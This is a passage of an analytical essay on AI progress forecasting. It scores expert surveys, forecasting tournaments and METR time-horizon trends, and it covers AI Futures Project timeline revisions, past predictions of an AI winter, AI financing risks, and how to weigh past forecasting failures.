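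The last two columns of the table contradict each other. For "all tasks", respondents estimated when unaided machines could do "every task better and more cheaply than human workers". For "all occupations", they estimated when machines could do the same for every occupation. An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task can do every occupation, and the second date should not be later than the first. In 2023 it was 69 years later. Sarma and colleagues attribute the gap to economic deployment taking longer than invention, but respondents to both versions of the question were told to consider feasibility and ignore adoption. Those asked about occupations had first considered particular jobs, such as surgeon, which perhaps made the obstacles easier to imagine.

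Smaller changes of wording also affect the forecasts. Some respondents gave the year for a fixed probability, and others gave the probability for a fixed year. According to Sarma and colleagues, such changes can move the answer by ten to fifteen years even when the definition stays the same. The median of 2047 is therefore a reasonable summary of a mood among researchers in late 2023, but a poor basis for plans that depend on getting the decade right.

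### Scoring the milestones of 2016

The 2016 survey also asked about specific achievements, and ten years later many of these can be scored.

| Milestone | Median forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2020 | Pluribus beat professionals at six-player poker in 2019 |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop employee | 2022 | Missed; robots fold laundry, but apparently not at that speed |
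| Write simple, readable Python code | 2024 | About three years early |
| Assemble any LEGO set from its instructions with ordinary robot hardware | 2024 | Missed |
| Write a good high-school essay | 2026 | About three years early |
| Drive a truck as an occupation | 2027 | Open; driverless trucks run on a few American routes |
| Outrun the fastest people over 5 km on two legs | 2028 | In April 2026 a humanoid ran a half marathon in Beijing faster than the human record |
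| Match the best entrants in the Putnam, an undergraduate mathematics contest | 2050 | 2025 |
| Routinely prove theorems good enough for top journals, and choose them | about 2059 | Largely met in 2026, though people often still choose the theorems |

The researchers forecast games well, missed by a few years on writing, and made very large errors on mathematics. The two tasks that need skilled fingers were the ones they expected too early, while running, which robots can practise in simulation, came sooner than forecast. They also got the order of some tasks wrong. In 2016 the typical respondent expected robots to fold laundry 28 years before AI won the Putnam.

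The table makes the researchers look more pessimistic than they were. A milestone dated 2050 can be scored in 2026 only if it has already happened, so every long forecast that can be scored so far was too late. Some of the remaining forecasts will probably prove too early. Respondents to the 2023 survey gave AI at least an even chance of doing several shorter tasks by 2028, including building a website that takes payments, writing a song that could pass for a popular musician's, and fine-tuning a language model. AI could do all three by 2026.

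### Steinhardt's contest

Surveys do not reward accuracy. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at Berkeley, arranged a contest in which forecasters competed for prize money by predicting the best AI results on four standard tests. They gave probability distributions. The table shows the combined median for June 2022.

| Test | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH, problems from high-school competitions | 12.7% | 50.3% |
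| MMLU, multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Recognising actions in short videos | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Classifying images altered to fool the program | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The best program had scored 6.9% on MATH when the contest began. The forecasters expected a gain of about 6 points, but the actual gain was over 43. They thought a score of 50% would take until about 2025. Their forecast for MMLU was also much too low. They were close on video and slightly too optimistic about altered images.

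The result on MATH came from Minerva, a Google language model with extra training on scientific papers and web pages that contained mathematics. Minerva wrote out its steps, solved each problem many times and took the most common answer. Google published the result just before the deadline. If it had waited a week, the forecasters would probably have seemed too optimistic about MATH, so one test score on one date is a rather unstable measure of judgement. Still, they had given a score this high almost no chance, and a good forecast allows for the possibility of a new method.

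### The Metaculus tournament

Open Philanthropy paid for a larger contest in 2019 on Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts. By June 2023, 69 of the 111 questions had a clear answer. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) checked where each answer fell within the combined forecast. If the forecasts are unbiased, half the answers should fall above its median and a tenth in its top tenth.

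Taken together, the answers showed no bias because errors in opposite directions cancelled out. The forecasters underestimated scores on AI tests and overestimated the growth of computing power and the number of papers in various branches of machine learning. They also slightly overestimated economic measures, such as the value of technology companies, but this error could be due to chance.

One reading is that AI improves surprisingly fast on well-defined tests while its wider effects lag. Prieto is wary of this reading, with good reason. One set of questions about computing power was about the world's top supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations and have little to do with training AI. Counts of new papers over six months may depend more on conference deadlines than on growth. Most of the questions also resolved before ChatGPT's release or soon after it.

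Metaculus's forecasts were not very accurate. Their log score averaged 0.70 on these questions, compared with 2.17 on all Metaculus questions about quantities. Spreading the probability evenly over the permitted range scores zero, and about 30% of the forecasts did worse than that. Accuracy did not improve with more forecasters on a question, and forecasts about two years ahead were no less accurate than those less than a year ahead. Forecasts that were too optimistic were usually far off, with the answer in the bottom tenth of the range.

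A smaller Metaculus tournament for the site's top forecasters and AI safety specialists averaged 1.77 on the same kind of question. This suggests that selecting forecasters helps, though only 11 of the tournament's questions about quantities had answers.

Forecasts for 2025 show that people sometimes overestimate AI's test scores. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) cites a survey whose respondents expected the best program to solve 88% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, by the end of the year. The best program solved 81%. The same respondents predicted only about half the revenue that the leading AI companies earned, the reverse of the pattern in Prieto's data.

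### The Forecasting Research Institute's tournament and panel

The Forecasting Research Institute, which Philip Tetlock co-founded, ran a tournament in 2022 with 80 experts and 89 "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in earlier contests. Both groups answered questions about AI and other possible sources of catastrophe, tried to persuade each other, and revised their answers.

One question was when an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school pupils. The superforecasters' median forecast was 2035 and the AI specialists' was 2030. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold standard in July 2025. On average, the superforecasters had put the chance of this happening by then at 2.3% and the specialists at 8.6%. Those forecasts earn Brier scores of about 0.95 and 0.84, far worse than the 0.25 for a 50% forecast. Both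 groups also thought it unlikely that programs would score as high as they did on MATH and MMLU by 2025.

The superforecasters' skill came mainly from questions about politics and economics, where things usually change slowly and the outside view works well. Relying on the outside view made their AI forecasts less accurate. The specialists did better on AI, but neither group was clearly more accurate on the tournament's other subjects, and one Olympiad result is not enough to show who is better at forecasting AI.

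In 2025 the institute started a standing panel of about 340 experts that answers new questions at regular intervals. Most of its forecasts are for 2027 or later, but one seems to have been resolved early. The panel's median estimate was a 60% chance, roughly, that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, or help substantially, by 2040. Alpöge and Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of those problems, came in 2026, probably about a decade earlier than the panel thought most likely.

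### How METR measures a time horizon

Test scores make poor trend lines because they cannot exceed 100%, and good programs soon reach that limit. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, instead measures the difficulty of a task by how long a skilled person takes to do it, a scale with no upper limit. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task that it completes half the time.

METR assembled 228 tasks, mostly in programming, machine learning and computer security, with answers that a computer can check. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, describe how it timed them. Typically about four professionals attempted each task, and METR took the geometric mean of the successful times. For 29% of the tasks it had no usable times and relied on an expert's value. The AI then tried each task several times. If p is its chance of success on tasks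 that take a person t minutes, METR fits the curve

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

where α measures the model's ability and β how quickly its success falls as tasks get longer. At p = ½ the left side is zero, so the horizon is the t for which log₂ t = α/β. At 80% the left side is ln 4, about 1.39, and log₂ t is lower by 1.39/β. With β at 0.6 (an invented value), the 80% horizon would be a fifth of the 50% horizon.

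METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns against several misreadings. The horizon does not measure how long a model can work unattended, and models usually finish a task several times faster than people. A model also does not have an even chance on every task at its horizon. When OpenAI's GPT-5 had a measured horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, it always succeeded on about a third of the tasks of roughly that length and always failed on another third. The people METR timed were new to each task, so a "two-hour task" takes a new employee two hours but takes less time for someone who knows the project.

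The figures below come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), except those in the last row, which come from Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026).

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 7 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
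| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |

GPT-5 has a longer horizon here than in METR's first measurement because METR changed the set of tasks, which raised its estimate by 55%.

In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos and a notice that its tasks could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours. METR had only 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had timed people on five of them.

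### Extending the line

The horizon has grown exponentially, but the estimated rate depends on the start date. METR found a doubling time of 196 days for models since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. Over one year, these rates multiply the horizon by about 3.6, 7 and 17. At the slowest rate, the horizon would grow from the 5.3 hours of Claude Opus 4.5 to about 260 hours, or six and a half working weeks, in the three years to late 2028. At the fastest rate, it would reach about 27,000 hours, or more than thirteen working years.

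Forecasts of AI time horizons have been both too high and too low. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) reported having seen fairly good arguments that horizons could reach eight hours by August 2025, when the best model's horizon was a little over two. In January 2026 Cotra, who later joined METR, forecast 24 hours for the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance of less than about 15. Within two months the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, and she concluded that she had been much too conservative. Her forecast is now hard to score because the old tasks can't measure a horizon as long as 24 hours.

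Several critics have reanalysed METR's data. Nguyen and Fithian allowed the relation between human time and difficulty to be nonlinear, and found that between 2 and 30 minutes, tasks that take people longer are hardly more difficult for AI. Extending a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. They do not dispute that the horizons grew exponentially. But models passed through this range in 2023 and 2024, so some of the measured growth in those years probably represents little gain in ability.

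*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, added the uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could raise or lower the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3. This is expected because an error that doubles every horizon does not change the slope of the trend. An error that grows with the length of the task would change the slope. For example, if METR timed stronger programmers on the harder tasks, it would have understated how long those tasks take most people, and its published data cannot rule this out.

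The most serious doubt about METR's trend line is whether it applies to ordinary work. METR's tasks are self-contained and a computer can mark them, so they are also the kind that AI companies can most easily train on. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of the line with figures from inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's own estimate for its research work and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam adds that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations imply. These figures do not refute METR's measurements, because METR had already said that models do worse on messier tasks and that horizons would differ greatly between fields, but they are a strong reason not to forecast progress in real research simply by extending the line.

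Kelly Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of six leading models met the research group Epoch AI's standard for its employees on tasks from Epoch's own work.

METR has since added much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented the results on 20 November and concluded that capabilities were also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities kept improving exponentially, but models were weaker at work that required judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

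### The AI Futures Project's revisions

The AI Futures Project, a small group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, has used METR's horizons to forecast when AI will take over AI research. Kokotajlo became known for a 2021 blog post forecasting the five years to 2026. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, by a blogger who helped write that scenario, judges that he got nearly all of it right. Two of the exceptions happened earlier than he had predicted. In 2022, AI beat people at the negotiating game Diplomacy, and the United States restricted chip exports to China.

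*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is a scenario in which AI automates programming and then research during 2027, and ends up far beyond human ability. Kokotajlo's median forecast at the time was 2028, already later than the scenario, and his co-authors' were later still. The group has since moved its dates both earlier and later.

| Time of forecast | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Full automation of coding | Kokotajlo 2029, Eli Lifland early 2030s |
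| Spring 2026 | Full automation of coding | Kokotajlo mid-2028, Lifland earlier by a similar amount |
| August 2026 | AI better than the best human researchers | Kokotajlo even odds before 2029 |
| November 2026 | AI better than the best human researchers | All the authors: likely in 2027 |

The rows use different milestones, so they are not a single series. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines full automation of coding as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for programming. The second milestone is stricter, requiring that the company would rather lose all its human researchers than have the world's best human team without AI.

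Events gave some support to the longer dates. In February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo graded the scenario's predictions for 2025 and found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, an estimate they later raised to about 75%. The scenario had scores on SWE-bench Verified rising from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025, but the best actual score was 74.5%. Its forecast of OpenAI's yearly revenue was closer, at $18 billion against an actual figure of about $20 billion. The group also found an error in its graph of coding horizons. Actual horizons were growing at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the group's model, but only 0.66 times the pace of the published curve.

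By August the group trusted time horizons less. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, write that nobody knows which horizon would correspond to full automation of coding, or whether any finite one would. They preferred to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers. They assume that the gain over working without AI doubles at regular intervals, so a speed-up of 1.5 times (a gain of 0.5) grows to 2, 3 and then 5. Their forecast dates became only slightly earlier.

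The largest revision came less than three months later. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated, according to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues' *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) interpreted this as AI's contribution alone making progress 1.7 times as fast, five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Besides the date in the table, the update gives a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

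They checked this with several calculations. Extending recent growth in the models' "research taste", roughly their skill at choosing experiments, gives July or September 2027. A trend in how much of Anthropic's research is automated gives late 2027, and employees' estimates of how much AI speeds them up give mid-2028. Among runs of their main model that matched a speed-up of 1.7, the median was February 2027. These calculations agree fairly well, but their agreement offers little reassurance because most of them depend on recent data from the same company.

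The evidence is also hard for outsiders to check. Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative, to keep it from competitors, and METR says that much of the redacted material could be read in more than one way. In even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive, a speed-up this large by November had less than a 4% chance. If the report was five times as likely to appear with a real speed-up as without one, a forecaster who started at 4% should have moved to about 17%. A higher estimate requires believing that the report is much stronger evidence than that, or that the model was wrong to begin with. Lifland and colleagues believe that the model was wrong, but are unsure why.

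The group deserves credit for moving its dates in both directions, because a forecaster whose revisions always go the same way could have anticipated the next one and made it earlier. But moving so far in response to one report suggests that the August forecast was too confident. The date in the new forecast is close, but the forecast may be hard to score because the milestone depends on what a company would prefer in a choice it will probably never face.

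## Predictions of a new AI winter since 2018

Since 2018, some critics have predicted that AI was about to enter another winter. No winter had come by December 2026, although several of these critics were right about a particular method or product. The latest warnings come from a central bank and are mostly about debt.

### Hendler's three conditions

Hendler (2008), in *Avoiding Another AI Winter*, asked whether AI was heading for another winter and answered, "Not if we take action now." James Hendler, an American AI researcher, blamed the winter of the 1980s on three conditions, which Wilson (2025), in *NLP Meets the World*, summarises:

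- The American government cut AI funding in the 1970s. Approved projects ran their course, so the effect came five to ten years later.
- AI researchers "disowned" expert systems, which worked in industry, and turned to topics where they had made less progress.
- Computers that could run AI programs became much cheaper and easier to own, which upset the existing order in research.

The collapse of the Lisp machine companies fits the third condition well. The first condition is doubtful, because overall American funding seems to have held up in the 1970s. Even if it had fallen in 1974, a delay of five to ten years would point to 1979–84, when funding was plentiful.

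Later critics kept Hendler's idea that people inside the field could see a winter coming. But most of them relied on the claim that the leading method had stopped improving, a condition that is not on his list.

### Piekniewski in 2018

In May 2018 the AI researcher Filip Piekniewski published *AI winter is well on its way*, a blog post that drew nearly a quarter of a million views. Piekniewski (2018) argued that deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, does not scale. Later networks had perhaps a thousand times as many weights as the one that won the 2012 image-recognition contest, but were nowhere near a thousand times as capable. He thought more computing power would achieve little without at least ten times as much data, which only simulated games could supply. He also pointed to the fatal Uber crash and, less convincingly, to how rarely a well-known researcher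 now posted on Twitter.

Piekniewski correctly identified data as the constraint but missed the largest supply of it, ordinary text from the internet. Researchers used that text to train larger networks, and in 2020 OpenAI's GPT-3, with 175 billion weights, could translate, answer questions and write passable prose. His prediction had implied that larger networks would bring little improvement outside games and that companies would lose interest. He was right that self-driving companies were in trouble, but their cutbacks did not spread to the rest of AI.

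He gave no date for the winter, comparing it to a stock market crash, which is almost certain to come but impossible to time. In a follow-up that October, *AI winter – update*, he called hype "a lagging indicator", so sold-out conferences did not count against his prediction, and very little else could. He also wrote in the follow-up that no program had solved the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, but three days later he added that OpenAI's program had.

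### Narrow learning in 2019

Mind Matters (2019) wrote that researchers at the year's main machine learning conference had admitted that "the end is near", but the remarks it cited described limits of deep learning and did not predict a stall. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google said that deep learning did not seem well suited to many of the remaining problems. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, said that machines learned "in a very narrow way" and needed far more data than people.

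Bengio's first point no longer held once a single network could do more than one task. Within months of the conference, GPT-3 could do many, often after seeing only a few examples. His second point is still true, since language models train on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime.

*AI Winter Sets In*, a newsletter article from about the same time, replied that there was little sign of a winter because AI was already earning significant revenue, which was a better indicator than the mood at conferences.

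### Marcus in 2022

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus made the best-known case against larger networks in an essay for *Nautilus*, *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022). OpenAI researchers had found in 2020 that language models predict words better as they grow. In their results, a standard measure of error fell roughly in proportion to

C^(−0.05)

where C is the computing power used in training. Ten times the computing power therefore cut the error by about 11%, and a hundred times cut it by about 21%.

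Marcus objected that predicting words is not the same as understanding them. He also thought the trend might stop, as trends in computer chips had, and cited research in which larger models gained little in truthfulness, reasoning or common sense. When he and a colleague gave GPT-3 a story about someone who adds a spoonful of grape juice to cranberry juice, it continued, "drink it. You are now dead." In a 2021 contest to play the dungeon game *NetHack*, a purely symbolic program had scored three times as high as the best neural network. Marcus wanted researchers to combine the two approaches, and was optimistic about AI if they did. He predicted that one method would stall, but did not forecast a general winter.

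Marcus's prediction implied that larger networks would keep failing at arithmetic and careful reasoning, but if such a limit exists, it lies further out than he predicted. By 2025 language models had reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and in November 2026 Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis.

He can fairly reply that the result came from the kind of combination he recommended, since Lean, which checked the proof, is a symbolic program. But a neural network was mainly responsible for finding the proof, a task he thought such networks were unsuited to. His complaint about reliability has held up better, because models still fail at some tasks that are no longer than others they always complete.

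### A forecast with a number

*The prospect of an AI winter*, a 2023 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, disputes William Eden's forecast of an AI winter. Eden expected one because he thought AI systems were too unreliable and hard to understand, hardware limits would keep them from getting much better, and they would not be very profitable. The post gives a 5% chance of a winter by 2030, defined as a fall of at least half in annual global investment in AI.

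The 5% forecast is the only one of these that anyone can score properly. Its Brier score will be 0.0025 if no such fall happens by the deadline and about 0.90 if one does. Eden's technical reason has already proved wrong, since models improved greatly in the three years after he gave it, but his doubt about profits is still unresolved.

### Diminishing returns in late 2024

In November 2024, several news organisations reported that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were gaining less than they had hoped from training larger models. The companies were running short of good new text, and the 2020 formula already implied that each further gain would cost many times more than the last. In an interview with Communications of the ACM, Marcus said he had coined the phrase "diminishing returns" for this in his 2022 essay.

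The reports were right about that method. GPT-4.5, OpenAI's largest model when it came out in February 2025, was only a modest improvement. But companies had already begun to train models differently. They gave a model problems whose answers a computer could check, let it write out long chains of reasoning, and rewarded the chains that ended in a correct answer. This training seems to have produced most of the later gains in mathematics and programming. The models of 2025 and 2026 improved faster than before on most tests, which is evidence against a general stall.

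The new method works best where checking is easy. It may therefore have moved the difficulty to work that nobody can mark automatically.

### How AI could lose its money without stalling

Four technical predictions in a row were wrong or too broad, but that is only weak evidence about whether investors will get their money back. Noguer i Alonso and Pacheco Aznar say that a method is in a "winter regime" when at least two of three constraints apply: it cannot represent the solution, it takes too long to compute, or it needs an unrealistic number of examples. This definition does not include financial returns, so a method can be free of all three constraints and still earn less than the companies using it have borrowed. Use of the internet, for example, kept growing when internet shares collapsed in 2000.

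The Bank of England has repeatedly warned about AI finance. Its *All chips in!* (October 2025) found that some measures of American share prices were close to their levels at the peak of the dot-com bubble, though it added that AI's effect on the economy might justify the prices. That December the Bank said that AI companies were quickly taking on more debt, according to Business Recorder's *UK banks can handle financial unrest amid AI fears*. By July 2026 investors were also buying many more shares with borrowed money, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *BoE publishes latest Financial Stability Report* (2026).

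The strongest warning came on 26 November, when the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) called the financing of AI "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and said that trouble in one place was now more likely to spread. Financing is circular when a supplier funds its own customer. For example, if a chipmaker invests $10 billion in an AI company that spends it on the chipmaker's chips, the chipmaker can report $10 billion in sales before any outside customer has paid for AI. If the AI company then fails, the chipmaker loses both its investment and a customer.

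The Bank of England expected the largest cloud companies to issue more than $305 billion of bonds for AI in 2026, over twice as much as in 2025, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). The Bank put their total debts and off-balance-sheet commitments at more than $4 trillion. Faisal (2026), in *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress*, points out that this total includes leases, guarantees and promises to buy equipment, so it is not an estimate of losses.

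### Investment and revenue in late 2026

Four companies account for much of the investment. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) collects their forecasts of capital spending for 2026, which include some spending on things other than AI.

| Company | Forecast in January | Forecast in October |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Google | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |
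| Microsoft | over $140 billion (Fitzgerald's estimate) | $170 billion |
| Total | over $640 billion | $720–740 billion |

Amazon can no longer pay for its investment out of current income. Its free cash flow, the money left after running costs and investment, went from $14.8 billion to minus $42.4 billion in a year, according to *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026). Alphabet's shares had their worst day ever in October, falling almost 13%, even though its cloud revenue had more than doubled. Demand still exceeded supply, according to Microsoft's finance chief, and the company cut its forecast because suppliers had delivered capacity late.

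Revenue has also grown extremely fast. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) calculates that the combined run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic, which extrapolates recent revenue to a full year, rose from $30 billion in January to $105 billion in August. By the end of October, Anthropic's run rate alone was about $81 billion, and *AI* (Parekh, 2026) puts OpenAI's at about $70 billion in November.

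Anthropic's spending commitments are much larger than its annual revenue. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026) reports that the company has agreed to $900.9 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, and expects about half of this to fall due by the end of 2030. That half averages roughly $108 billion a year, a third more than the company's October 2026 revenue run rate. Anthropic would easily cover these payments if its revenue kept growing at the 2026 rate. But *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped* (Ehsan, 2026) notes that the company warns in its own filing that growth may slow sharply. A company with large fixed commitments can get into trouble even while its revenue is rising.

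### How a fall in investment would slow research

AI companies use the same kinds of chips to serve customers and to run experiments. If money became scarce, a company would probably protect the work that brings in revenue and cut back on experiments and large training runs. It would then find new methods more slowly, and might miss the next one that gets around a limit, like those that companies found after 2024.

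A cut in spending would slow progress gradually, because existing data centres would keep running. As a hypothetical example, suppose that companies spend $100 billion, $200 billion and $400 billion on equipment in successive years, and all of it still works. If they then halve their annual spending to $200 billion, their $700 billion stock of equipment still grows by 29% the next year, compared with 114% if they had doubled their spending again. Owners who went bankrupt might also sell their equipment cheaply, which would help researchers elsewhere.

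Funding could remain high even in a winter by the 2023 post's definition. Fitzgerald's figures imply that the four companies spent about $250 billion in 2024. If they cut their forecast 2026 spending by half, to about $365 billion, they would still spend nearly 50% more than in 2024.

### Who could stop the funding

In 1973 the chairman of one British council could change the prospects of the whole field by commissioning a report. In 1988 a single American agency cut its new AI spending. Private investors also funded AI in the 1980s, but the start-ups they backed had few customers. Today large companies pay for most AI research out of profits from advertising, shopping and software, and increasingly with borrowed money, and millions of customers pay for the results. No official could end this funding by commissioning a report, so Hendler's first condition matters much less than it did.

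However, today's funders, though numerous, depend on one another. Share prices, bonds and chip orders are all based on the same expectation of future AI revenue, which investors can revise faster than an agency can change its budget. In one week of November 2026, Nasdaq-listed companies lost more than $4 trillion in value, though prices partly recovered and the damage to other markets was limited.

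Hendler's third condition may also return in a new form. Anyone can download open-weight models, and some cost less to run than the leading companies' models. The Bank of England raised open-weight models as a security risk, but they could also undercut the companies that have borrowed most, much as ordinary workstations undercut Lisp machines. AI would then keep improving and spreading while its main investors lost money.

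### Whether institutions will set the pace

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly rather than stall. They do not expect a sudden transformation, because they think the speed at which people and organisations change will limit AI's effects on society. For instance, AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years. They treat such delays as a starting point for asking whether regulators can make testing faster. Narayanan and Kapoor took a similar position in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay that compared AI to electricity and the internet.

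In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because deep learning would do better within five years. In 2022 Gary Marcus wrote that it had not replaced a single radiologist. Institutions were only part of the reason, because reading scans proved harder for machines than Hinton had expected. A radiologist's job also includes much besides reading scans.

If Kapoor and colleagues are right, the debts could fall due before the revenue arrives, causing a financial winter for AI even if technical progress continued. Revenue so far is evidence against this, because few products have ever spread so quickly. But fast subscription sales may not predict how soon organisations such as hospitals will adopt AI, because reorganising them takes much longer than buying a subscription.

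The opposing view is that AI will speed up AI research itself, as the AI Futures Project expects. An AI company does not need a clinical trial to test a new training method, so most of the institutions that slow other industries would not slow this work. There could still be bottlenecks inside the research. If AI makes a share f of the work s times as fast, the whole becomes faster by a factor of

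1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

If AI made 80% of the work ten times as fast, research as a whole would go only about 3.6 times as fast. Even if that 80% took no time, research could go no more than five times as fast. Computer engineers call this limit Amdahl's law. The calculation assumes that the mix of work stays the same, but researchers would probably do more of the work that AI had sped up. The disagreement is largely about whether AI can take over the remaining 20%, which may include choosing questions and judging results.

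*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) reports a July test in which AI agents wrote two research papers. The researchers who had written two existing papers reviewed them, scoring one a 2 and the other a 1 on a scale from 1 to 6. They complained of poorly motivated experiments, a lack of new ideas and impenetrable prose. People surveyed about the test had typically given the agents a 30% chance of at least a weak acceptance. Two papers are a small sample, and newer models have come out since.

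METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed points the other way, but the two findings are compatible because AI could greatly speed up a laboratory's programming and checking while people still choose the experiments. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the test regularly with better models, and a paper that passed would be evidence against their view of how AI research will develop. Even then, somebody would have to keep paying for the computing power that AI systems doing research would need for their experiments.

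## How to judge a field that progresses slowly

Long-term funders of AI research have to decide how much the slow years count against it. People often argue that the latest forecast of human-level AI deserves little trust because all the earlier ones failed. This argument has some merit, but how much depends on which past forecasts one counts and why they failed.

### The argument from past failures

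Every forecast that human-level AI would arrive by a date now past was wrong, but the same is true of any technology that does not exist yet. In 1902, the year before the Wright brothers flew, forecasts of powered flight had just as bad a record. An unbroken run of failed forecasts therefore doesn't show whether success is a year or a century away.

How much to discount researchers' forecasts depends on the reference class. Simon predicted that a computer would be chess champion within ten years, but it took forty for a computer to beat the champion. A forecaster relying on that case would multiply researchers' timelines by four. In 2016, the typical machine learning researcher expected AI to match the best Putnam contestants in 34 years, or by 2050. AI did it in 2025, whereas multiplying the timeline by four would have moved the forecast to 2152.

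In *The AI people have been right a lot*, the journalist Dylan Matthews uses a reference class with a much better record. He recalls acquaintances who staked their careers on AI in the 2010s, which he thought was a bad bet at the time. Several of them now have leading roles in the field. But he chose these people after their bets had succeeded, and it is easier to predict correctly that AI will matter enormously than to predict what will happen by a given date.

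In a study of AI timelines, Muehlhauser (2016) noticed that the median forecast of human-level AI had moved about a year later with each calendar year, which seemed to justify discounting such forecasts. He suggested that people who have no idea when something will arrive say 10 to 50 years, because a shorter estimate seems rash and a longer one overconfident. The pattern ended when the expected wait in the largest surveys fell sharply between 2022 and 2023. Muehlhauser also predicted confidently that human-level AI would not arrive within ten years, and he was right by his own definition, which required a machine to match typical workers in 95% of occupations.

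We can infer little about timing from old failures if their cause is gone. Muehlhauser cites the AI researcher Stuart Russell, who argued that several uses of AI had recently become good enough to sell. He said that small improvements were then worth large sums, which attracted more investment, and that industry had probably spent more in five years than governments had since the field began. A forecast from 1970 was about what a few laboratories could do with slow computers, so its failure is weak evidence about an industry that spends hundreds of billions of dollars a year.

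### What ten years without success should change

Suppose a funder thinks it equally likely that a goal is "near", with a 50% chance of success in any ten years, or "far", with a 5% chance. Ten years pass without success. This had a 50% chance of happening if the goal was near and a 95% chance if it was far, so the probability of "near" becomes

(0.5 × 0.5) / (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.95) = 0.25 / 0.725 ≈ 34%

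The chance of success in the next ten years falls from 27.5% to about 20%, which should make us somewhat less hopeful but hardly justifies closing the field.

Repeated failure is much stronger evidence. The probability of "near" drops to 22% after a second such decade and to about 1% after a seventh. Seventy years without human-level AI therefore nearly rule out that it was near, in this sense, all along, but they don't count against the view that it became near around 2015, since anyone who holds that view also expects failure until then. A funder can reasonably start counting again after a real change in conditions, but should be able to say what changed.

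### Laplace's rule and Davidson's priors

Somebody had to supply the 50% and the 5% in that example. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace avoided needing such numbers when he asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow, given only that it has risen every day so far. His rule of succession treats each day as a trial with the same unknown chance of success, and initially assumes that every value of that chance is equally likely. After n failures and no successes, the chance that the next trial succeeds is 1/(n + 2), as if there had been one success and one failure before the first trial.

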